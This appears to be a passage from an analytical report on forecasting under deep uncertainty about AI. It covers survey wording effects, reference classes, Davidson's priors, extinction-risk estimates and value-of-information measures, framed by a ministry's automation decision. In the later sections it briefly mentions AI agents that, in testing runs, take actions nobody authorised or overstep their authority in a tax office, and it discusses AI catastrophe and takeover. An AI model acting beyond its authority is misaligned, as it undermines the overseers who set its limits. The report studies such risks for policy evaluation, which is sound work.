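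Smith and Stern class such cases as intractable, a category that covers questions for which nobody can formulate the relevant calculation. They point out that people may still know something useful. For example, a coffee cup dropped from a great height onto a hard floor will shatter, though nobody can compute the number of pieces. They also suggest asking whether a probability is below some small figure instead of asking for the probability itself. The ministry can do this with its 22% threshold even if nobody has a model.

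If the advisers can't agree on that either, the missing model counts towards deep uncertainty. But the ministry should first check whether it is missing only because nobody has tried to write one. It could give an economist and an engineer a week to draft one each. If they choose much the same quantities and links, the ministry can compare their results. If their drafts are incompatible and neither can say what evidence would decide between them, the ministry has found the conflict between models that it was looking for. A single model written by one official the week before the decision can't show whether credible models conflict, however precise its answer.

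## Asking the same question in different ways

When nobody has a credible model of office automation, the ministry has to rely on people's judgement. But anyone can produce a number when asked, even if they had no opinion beforehand. To find out whether people already had an opinion, the ministry can split a large group in half at random, give each half a differently worded version of the same question, and compare the answers. Large random halves contain much the same mix of opinions, so any big difference between their answers comes from the wording.

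Someone who has measured a door will give the same height in feet as in metres, but people guessing the height of a distant tower may say 100 metres when asked in metres and 200 feet (61 metres) when asked in feet. The guessers are probably making up an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Grace and colleagues, who found wording effects in their own survey, argue that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question move the answers a lot, even the average answer to any one version is not an accurate guide.

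Each person should see only one version. Someone who sees both may notice that they are equivalent and make the answers match, which hides the effect.

### Anchors and lists of options

Two effects matter particularly for forecasts. The first is anchoring, in which people's answers shift toward a number or example they have just seen. If the ministry asks whether the chance of automation is above or below 70% and then asks for an exact figure, it will probably get higher answers than if it had first asked about 5%.

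How a question divides up the outcomes also affects the answers. People tend to spread probability over the options they are shown, so they will probably rate "by 2035" as less likely when it is listed with four alternatives than when the question is yes-or-no.

Answers to only one version of a question can't show how large these effects are. One defender of LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress noted that the average expert had given the slow scenario only 28%, so most experts apparently didn't think it was too ambitious as a minimum. In the discussion under *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, Bouchard replied that if the figure had been 95%, people could have argued just as easily that respondents had seen past the wording. Connacher Murphy said that LEAP was adding tests of wording and would publish the results.

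### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts has tested the effect of question wording in its surveys since 2016. The surveys cover milestones such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was to arrive within set periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years.

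Both formats ask for points on the same curve. Someone who expects a 50% chance at 20 years should say "20 years" in the first format and "50%" in the second. AI Impacts' reanalysis gives these median answers:

| Respondents asked for a year | Respondents asked for a probability |
|---|---|
| 10% chance in 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance in 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
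| 90% chance in 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

The people who gave probabilities put the 10% and 50% points twice as far away as the other group did. When Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, the 50% point was still 34 years away for the people who gave probabilities and 17 for the others. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

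The surveys can still track changes in opinion. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. An analyst who keeps the question format fixed can tell that researchers now expect HLMI sooner, but not when they expect it.

### Tasks or occupations

A second experiment produced a much larger gap. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to answer questions about either HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

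Respondents in every survey have put it decades later. The first three rows below come from Grace and colleagues, and the last is from the survey published in September 2026, as Portfolio reports it.

| Survey taken in | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years | Wait for FAOL ÷ wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
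| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap in years between the HLMI and FAOL dates has shrunk since 2022, but both dates have also moved closer to the present. The wait for FAOL has grown relative to the wait for HLMI in every round.

The FAOL dates are also less solid than they look. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for FAOL looked no further than 50 years ahead, and their median answer for that period was 10%. Any later date for this group comes from the fitted curves, which assume that full automation will happen eventually. The raw answers avoid this problem:

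| Question | Median years until a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 70 | 2% |

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes the wait 3.5 times as long in one format and cuts the odds within 20 years by a factor of 21 in the other. Suppose the ministry had a 20-year plan with the same thresholds of 22% and 67%. The task question gives a chance of 50% in one format and 30% in the other, and both would favour the pilot. The occupation question gives 2%, which would favour waiting.

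### Are the two definitions equivalent?

The gap is evidence of unstable opinion only if the two questions mean the same thing, and they may not. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but their 2024 preprint lists several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may have answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption, despite the instructions.

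The order of the questions also differed. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

If respondents expect software to master mental work decades before robots master physical work, their view is coherent and they answered two different questions. If they gave a later date because they had just thought about surgeons, their opinion was easy to move. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to change one feature at a time, for example by putting the list of occupations after the main question for a random half of respondents. AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical from round to round, which helps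 it measure trends but doesn't separate the explanations.

A third way of asking the question gave a result close to the HLMI date. In 2023, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. At the same pace, the median time left to reach that level was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This slightly supports the earlier HLMI date, although human-level performance in one area requires less than HLMI and the calculation doesn't account for faster progress.

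### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Most readers see only one of the two dates. Tom Adamczewski, who wrote the 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the one for HLMI and one gave both. He therefore combined the answers to both questions with equal weight. The median forecast in his combined version gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

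Adamczewski also changed how the analysis turned answers into curves. Grace and colleagues had used a family of curves that can pass exactly through only two of a person's three points, and some of the fits were very poor. One respondent had put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but on the fitted curve it was 99.98%. Adamczewski's replacement passes through all three points, but using it hardly changed the combined forecast, which depended far more on the wording of the question.

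In a footnote, Adamczewski concedes that the combined range of answers is wide partly because the question was worded in different ways. Purists, he writes, might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He considers this a rather philosophical point and thinks a useful summary has to combine the versions anyway.

Averaging the answers is reasonable for a newspaper chart, but it doesn't turn unstable answers into a settled opinion, so the purists' point still matters for classification. Combining versions of the question also makes disagreement look larger, because two people with identical beliefs may give dates decades apart if they saw different versions. An analyst should therefore measure disagreement within one version, where it is still large. Among respondents who gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers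 ran from 4% to 75%.

### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

The most extreme result comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The institute published the findings in 2023, in the report that *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces. It asked 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US according to Williams, for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

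In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

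Since 5% is 1 in 20, the first pair of answers differs by a factor of 750,000. For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $50 billion at 5% and about $67,000 at 1 in 15 million. A $10 billion programme to prevent it would therefore be well worth funding if the probability were 5%, but far too expensive if it were 1 in 15 million.

The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. People may have found tiny numbers easier to express as "1 in X", or the examples may have anchored their answers. The median of 1 in 15 million is suspiciously close to the figure for the newborn president. But percentages may also anchor people by prompting them to choose a whole number between 1 and 99. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, with and without examples in each format.

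Murphy saw the result as a problem of measurement in forecasting low probabilities, not an ordinary wording effect. This distinction limits how far the result applies, because a person who can't tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million may have no trouble telling 30% from 60%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the ministry's question. But the distinction doesn't help anyone deciding on the $10 billion programme, who still has to choose between the two figures.

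AI researchers may be less easily swayed than the public. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, argues in its FAQ that their median answer of 5% on extinction is unlikely to stand for something tiny. Someone who believed 0.0001% and felt they had to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they had all meant tiny numbers. Those who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI, and so were more likely to have compared the risk with other rare events, gave similar or slightly higher figures. She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen the "1 in X" effect only once, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable.

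These arguments make it unlikely that the 5% is a slip, but they don't show what the same researchers would have answered in the other format. Even an effect of a factor of 100, much smaller than 750,000, would turn 5% into 0.05%.

### Why the test needs a baseline

Wording can change answers to ordinary questions as well as deep ones. If the ministry counted every wording effect as a sign of deep uncertainty, it would classify almost every question as deep. It has to compare how a change in wording affects its own question with how the same change affects an easier one.

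AI Impacts also asked when machines could replace retail salespeople, so the answers can serve as a rough baseline for the effect of asking for a year rather than a probability. The table shows the date when the probabilities respondents gave reached 50%, and where that date falls among the answers of those who gave a year.

| Milestone | 50% point among people who gave probabilities | Position among the dates from people who gave a year |
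|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 20 years | 85th percentile |
| HLMI | 40 years | Below the 85th percentile, which is 50 years |

By this measure, the question's format changed the answers at least as much for shop work as for HLMI. The doubling from 20 years to 40 therefore seems to come from a general difference in how people handle dates and probabilities, and isn't evidence that HLMI is unusually uncertain.

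Percentiles can understate an effect when opinions vary widely, as they do for HLMI, so an analyst should also compare the change in years or odds. Retail sales is also an imperfect baseline. The middle half of respondents put the chance that machines could replace salespeople by 2043 between 30% and 90%, which suggests they didn't find the question easy. An uncertain baseline sets the threshold too high, so the test may miss real instability.

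The task-or-occupation effect has no baseline of this kind. A survey could create one by asking one random group when machines will be able to do every task a retail salesperson does, and another group when machines will be able to do the occupation. If the second group's dates were also about four times as far away, the gap between HLMI and FAOL would mostly reflect a general belief that jobs are more than their tasks.

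### Running the test

The ministry's twelve advisers are too few to test whether wording changes their answers. If the ministry split them at random into two groups of six, all four engineers would land in the same group about 6% of the time. Based on the advisers' latest answers, that group's median would then be 27.5% and the other's at most 16.5%. The two medians would fall on opposite sides of the 22% threshold even if everyone had seen the same wording. The ministry needs a larger group of similar people, and can proceed as follows.

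1. Write two versions and look for a case in which one would come true and the other wouldn't. If there is one, they are different questions.
2. Choose a baseline question that covers the same period and that respondents know more about, and write it in the same two versions.
3. Have a few people answer aloud, to find out whether they understand the versions in the same way.
4. Assign each person at random to one version and keep them on it for both questions.
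5. Convert the answers to a common scale and compare medians. A few wild answers can ruin a mean. In 2023, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.
6. Check whether luck could explain the difference by shuffling all the answers into two random piles many times and counting how often the piles differ as much as the real groups did.
7. Compare the effect with the baseline, then see whether what remains would change the decision.

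Suppose the ministry recruits 300 economists and engineers. Half estimate the chance that, by the end of 2035, AI systems will do more than half of office work without people checking it. The others estimate the chance that people will still do or check at least half of it. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so the ministry subtracts the second group's answer from 100. The baseline question also has two versions, one asking whether more than half of today's bank branches will have closed by the same date and the other whether at least half will still be open.

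| Question | Median in the first version | Median in the second version, after subtraction | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank branches | 60% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Office work | 40% | 15% | 3.8 |

The effect on office work is about 2.5 times the baseline effect. To see whether that matters, the ministry can remove the baseline effect by moving the two office figures towards each other until the ratio of their odds has fallen by a factor of 1.5. If it changes both odds by the same factor, the figures become 35% and 18%. One still favours the pilot and the other waiting, so the third sign is present. If the second office figure had been 31% instead of 15%, the ratio would have been about 1.5, the same as for bank branches, and the ministry should have ignored the difference.

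### When answers stay the same

Similar answers to differently worded questions show only that the answers are stable under the changes tested. In 2023, AI Impacts' differently worded questions about extinction all had median answers of 5% or 10%. But they all asked for a percentage, so the results don't show whether the answers would differ if the questions asked for "1 in X" instead.

Some changes to a question are too small to test whether people have a settled opinion. In 2023, half of the respondents who were asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw an extra example about biased systems. Grace and colleagues found that the example made no difference, but that hardly shows the respondents' opinions were settled.

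People can also give the same answer to every version because they are repeating a published figure, so the ministry should ask them where their number came from.

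## Searching for a reference class

Other people can check an adviser's estimate if it comes from a record of similar cases. Suppose an official wants to know whether a half-built data centre will open on time, and 30 of the last 40 comparable projects did. The base rate is 75%, which the official can adjust for anything unusual, such as a contractor running out of money. People who agree on little else can accept the 75%, provided they accept that the 40 projects are comparable. On many questions about AI, people can't agree on which past cases are comparable, and this is the fourth sign of deep uncertainty.

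### One case, many classes

Every case belongs to many classes, and the same outcome is more common in some than in others. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the reference class problem. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a puzzle in which that advice fails. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid for admission. Ten of the 1,000 were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians. The narrowest class is Canadian Scouts, but Alfred is the only one, so there is no one else to calculate a rate from. A narrower class always fits the case better but has fewer members.

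Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every main account of probability has its own version of the problem, including the Bayesian one, though many people think it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. A Bayesian, for example, still has to decide how much it matters that Alfred is a Scout.

Every case belongs to some class, so analysts will rarely find none. More often, they will find several defensible classes whose rates are too far apart to use.

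### Listing the classes and their rates

The ministry can run the search in four steps.

1. Each adviser lists the classes that seem relevant before anyone calculates a rate. This makes it harder to choose a class for the answer it gives.
2. For each class, someone explains why its members resemble the case in ways that affect the outcome, and someone else gives the best objection.
3. The ministry computes each rate from counts. Survey percentages don't qualify. Saeri and colleagues warn that the probabilities in their own study summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.
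4. The ministry drops any class that nobody will still defend, and compares the remaining rates with the thresholds for its decision.

The third step is awkward when the event has never happened, because a simple count gives a rate of zero even after only three trials. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* trials without a success:

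Chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

Chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials = *k* ÷ (*n* + *k* + 1)

The first formula gives the same answer as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a simple count. The second accounts for how each further failure lowers the estimate for the next trial.

AI systems have never done most of a country's office work without supervision. The ministry's advisers suggest three ways to count the failures so far. The number of earlier technologies is made up.

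| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Chance in the next trial | Chance by the end of 2035 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of AI research | 70 | 1.4% | 11% | Wait |
| A year of work on frontier systems, the most advanced general-purpose AI | 10 | 8.3% | 45% | Pilot |
| A new technology | 100 | 1.0% | 1% | Wait |

The last row treats AI as a whole as a single trial, so its 1% applies to any date. Each row has some merit. Researchers have wanted to automate mental work since the field began in 1956, but for most of that time their computers were far too weak, which is a reason to count only the last ten years. The third class includes the adviser's favourite examples of inventions that were supposed to empty offices and didn't, though unlike AI, few of them could write a letter. The rates fall on both sides of the ministry's 22% threshold, so the sign is present unless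 the advisers can agree to drop either the second row or the other two.

### Why the choice of trial matters

Counting the same 70 years in months barely changes the result. There would be 840 failures so far and 108 trials to come, and the chance by the end of 2035 would still be 11%. After a long run of failures, the rule gives the future trials as a share of all trials, past and future. The result therefore depends on when the count starts and what it measures. If the ministry counted hours of research instead of years, and expected as many hours in the next nine years as in the previous 70, the chance would be about 50%.

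The data can't show which count is right, because every count consists entirely of failures. The advisers have to choose on other grounds, usually their ideas about how technology develops. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly disagreements of this kind, and only secondarily disagreements about the technology itself. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but thinks the succession of technologies keeps accelerating. Whether someone expects AI to level off therefore depends on whether they treat it as one more technology or as the latest stage of the succession.

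The choice of reference class can go badly wrong. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction as a guide to technological change in general. By 1909 he was predicting that the pace of progress would approach infinity by 2025 at the latest.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most developed attempt to constrain these choices. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the probability that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He asked what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had yet built AGI.

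Laplace's rule, with 64 failed years, gives about 20%. Davidson rejected this figure because the rule starts by assuming a 50% chance of success in the first year. In 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. It would have given 83% if each trial lasted two years and 99% if each lasted a month, so early in a record even the length of a trial matters. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and Davidson thought the starting assumption should take that into account. His replacement for Laplace's formula, in its simplest form, is:

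Chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (*N* + *n*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success in the first trial, and Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. A larger *N* makes success less likely at the start, but each failure then lowers the estimate by less. If someone chooses *N* to give, say, a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, it no longer matters whether a trial lasts a year or a month.

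To choose *N*, Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of AGI in the first year of research | How informative Davidson thought the class was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | Most |
| Technologies that have transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
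| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. The class he found most relevant had 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. All came from fields that had succeeded, so he adjusted his cautious estimate for that bias. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300.

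If each calendar year is a trial, the central value gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. It gives 8% if the trials measure growth in the total work done by AI researchers, and 15% if they measure growth in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Davidson expected both to increase rapidly, which would mean many more trials before 2036. He then combined the versions, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and gave less weight to versions under which the failures so far were unlikely. His central answer was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

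One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the method, called the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success could tell us anything about later trials. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection by comparing his formula with models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, which makes early success almost impossible. After a few decades, the two approaches agreed to within a factor of two. This is a decent defence of the formula, but it doesn't justify the inputs. Davidson set the weights by intuition, called his arguments from all four reference classes fairly weak, and expected other people to get different results.

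His answer can still be usable despite its wide range. If the ministry's question had been about AGI by 2036, every figure from 1% to 18% would have favoured waiting. Only his least cautious combination, which measured computing power and started the count in 2000, gave a figure as high as 28%.

The figures are now outdated. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how capable AI systems were and how quickly they were improving, and offered the result as a starting point for people to update. His central inputs gave only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. By early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Most of the difference comes from evidence that no reference class in his table contains.

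### The argument over extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to past cases, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction from AI.

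Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that AI differs from other risks in degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is close enough to set a price. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from how frequency varies with energy. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

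One reply is that several partial analogies can still narrow the range. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tries this, giving reasons for and against each reference class. Some of its rates follow, using a 50-year period where a period applies.

| What the rate measures | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of species that die out when a far more capable species appears | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
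| Chance of human extinction from other alleged threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Chance of human extinction from an invention that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Share of products with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |

It is easy to object to these reference classes. Humans may have wiped out large mammals in ways that have no counterpart in AI. A faulty car is very different from an AI system with the wrong aims. Humanity has survived every threatening invention on the list, so the figures for that class come mostly from the assumption made before counting. If humanity hadn't survived them, no one would be here to compile the list.

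Freitas-Groff found a chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other with its own favourite class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which class one must rely on to reach a high or low figure. In this case, people who give more weight to what humans did to other animals should be more worried.

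That helps explain why people disagree, but it doesn't produce a number they can share. The result also depends on the method of averaging. For the species class, Freitas-Groff gets 6.7% with a weighted arithmetic mean and 0.5% with a weighted geometric mean. The $10 billion programme against a $1 trillion disaster pays off only if the probability is above 1%, so the choice of mean determines whether it is worth funding.

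Another reply is that superforecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied them for two decades, defends the method even for events that look unique. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that human extinction from AI is much less like any past case than a Greek exit was, and that skill at forecasting politics may not carry over to it.

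They add that a forecaster's record can't reveal a habit of overestimating very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Even under a scoring rule that punishes overconfidence heavily, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling from their scores who was better. This seems a strong point against relying on track records for tiny probabilities. It is weaker for estimates of 10% or 20%, but no forecasts of AGI have yet resolved, so nobody can check how well calibrated the forecasters are.

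A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, and it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They favour policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible. The reader asked whether such policies should also have to work if the danger is great. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, but that is a judgement about values, and the lack of a reference class doesn't support it. They have a stronger case that the available classes can't yield a probability that a sceptic would have to accept, which is all the fourth sign requires.

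### Finding a class for part of the question

When no reference class fits the whole question, one may fit part of it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of historical data as one reason AI risk is so uncertain. It recommends setting out the causal steps that lead to a harm and estimating each one.

The ministry could split its question into two steps. First, AI systems have to become good enough to do most office work. Then employers have to hand the work over before the end of 2035. Suppose nobody can find a usable reference class for the first step, and the advisers' estimates run from 20% to 90%. For the second, they agree, based on records of earlier office software, that the chance of such fast adoption is between 10% and 20%. Multiplying the two gives a chance between 2% and 18%, so the ministry should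 wait, even though the first step has no reference class.

The calculation works only if the second estimate assumes that the first step has already happened. Employers might adopt excellent AI much faster than they adopted spreadsheets. If the chance of fast adoption given excellent AI were 40%, the top of the range would be 36%, which favours the pilot. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such connections between steps.

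### Questions with counts

The reference class problem shrinks when people make the same sort of prediction many times. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital that predicts which patients will have to return. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% chance of returning, and another gives each of them a 60% chance. If 580 later return, the first model is wrong about this group, and the hospital can correct it. Analysts can remove most of the disagreement by repeating this wherever two models differ, although the right probability for any one patient remains open to argument.

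Some questions about AI now have many comparable cases to count. Official testers can run an AI agent many times and record how often it does something nobody authorised. Suppose it happens in 12 of 200 runs. An analyst who began with Laplace's assumption would now expect it in 6.4% of further runs. Another analyst, who began with an estimate of about 10% and gave it only the weight of ten imaginary runs, would expect 6.2%. With enough cases, the starting assumption hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise accept forecasts of AI's performance on particular tasks and of its economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on them.

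The agreement covers only further runs of the same test with the same agent. If the ministry wants to know how often the agent would overstep its authority in a tax office, one adviser may treat the test as the right reference class, while another points out that the test was designed to tempt the agent and that a tax office has different software and temptations. A few hundred supervised runs in the tax office would give them a closer reference class.

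## Looking for a near-term event that would settle something

The ministry could also use supervised runs in a tax office to learn which of its advisers forecasts well. Each adviser could predict how often the agent will overstep its authority, and the result would arrive within weeks. But on the main question, an adviser who says 10% and one who says 80% can both keep their estimates until the end of 2035. The ministry can therefore look for a near-term proxy, an event whose result will come soon and should change people's answers to the main question. If it can't find one, the fifth sign of deep uncertainty is present.

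### Four conditions

A useful proxy meets four conditions.

1. It resolves before the decision. If the ministry decides in March, a survey of employers due in 2030 comes too late, though it may help at a later review.
2. Both sides accept the resolution rule in advance.
3. Its result is in doubt. Nobody learns much from an event that everyone expects.
4. The result would move people's answers.

Without such an event, nobody can score the forecasts. The most common score is the squared error, where lower is better. An estimate of 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A weather forecaster collects hundreds of these scores a year and soon finds out whether their 80% estimates are usually too high. Someone forecasting the automation of office work by 2035 gets a single score, years after the ministry has spent the money. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario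 Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. This lack matters most when people already disagree, because no result will correct them before they have to decide.

People often don't agree beforehand on how to decide whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI forecasts with that of forecasts superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute's survey on when AI would beat the superforecasters' accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several models were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

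Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work to clients, rejected the test. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the benchmark has a fundamental flaw that a planned new round with human forecasters would not fix. It adds that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in the company's own work, though it admits that the sample is small. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its objection would have been easier to judge if both organisations had agreed on the rule, including whether a tie counts, before seeing the result.

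### Two camps and one event

An event can settle very little even if it happens on time, its result is uncertain beforehand, and everyone agrees on how to judge it. Suppose two camps estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and each says how a particular event in the next few years would change its estimate.

| | Camp A | Camp B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If the event happens | 22% | 5.5% | 16.5 points |
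| If it doesn't | 18% | 0.5% | 17.5 points |

At least 16.5 points of the 19-point gap will remain whether or not the event happens. Each camp's estimate today should be the average of its two later estimates, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is, so camp A must give the event a 50% chance and camp B 10%. That difference is large but explains little of the gap, because if camp B accepted camp A's 50%, its estimate of catastrophe would rise only to 3%. The other 17 points come from different views of what the event would mean and from matters unrelated to it.

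Percentage points understate the effect on camp B, whose estimate would rise more than fivefold if the event happened. The camps' odds differ by a factor of about 25 today. That factor would fall to about 5 if the event happened and rise to about 44 if it didn't, leaving the camps further apart by this measure.

### Measuring the value of an answer

The Forecasting Research Institute measures how much a proxy would teach one person by its value of information. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define it with a standard distance between an old probability *p* and a new one *q*:

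D(*q*, *p*) = *q* × ln(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln[(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*)]

Value of information = *c* × D(*y*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*n*, *p*)

Here *p* is the person's present answer to the main question, *c* is the chance they give the proxy, and *y* and *n* are the answers they would give after a "yes" and a "no". The distance is zero if the answer doesn't change. Multiplying by *c* gives a shocking event a low value if the person thinks it almost certainly won't happen.

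Someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn, so the institute also divides the result by the value of learning the answer to the main question, which is −*p* × ln *p* − (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *p*). By this measure, the event in the table would give camp A about 0.25% of all it could learn and camp B about 11%, so camp B could reasonably call the event a good test while camp A called it nearly irrelevant.

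A question can have only modest value even if one answer would change someone's mind dramatically. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI, at least half of each group had some question worth 5–10% of the maximum or more. To show what a value in this range means, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, their estimate would fall to 6.2%, and otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. By the formula, this event is worth about 5% of the maximum, mostly because the large update is unlikely.

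A companion measure, the value of discrimination, estimates how much of a disagreement between two people an answer would remove. It applies the same kind of distance to their two estimates and uses a compromise between their forecasts for the proxy. For camps A and B, the compromise is 25%, and learning the answer would remove about 8% of their disagreement on average. A negative value means that the answer would probably increase their disagreement.

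Neither measure accounts for the decision. Suppose an AI system will process a month of benefit claims unsupervised for the ministry, and auditors will report in February on whether it made more mistakes than the staff. The advisers say how the result would change their latest answers.

| | Median economist | Median engineer | Gap | Best option for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 13.5% | 40% | 26.5 points | Wait; pilot |
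| The system passes | 24% | 50% | 26 points | Pilot; pilot |
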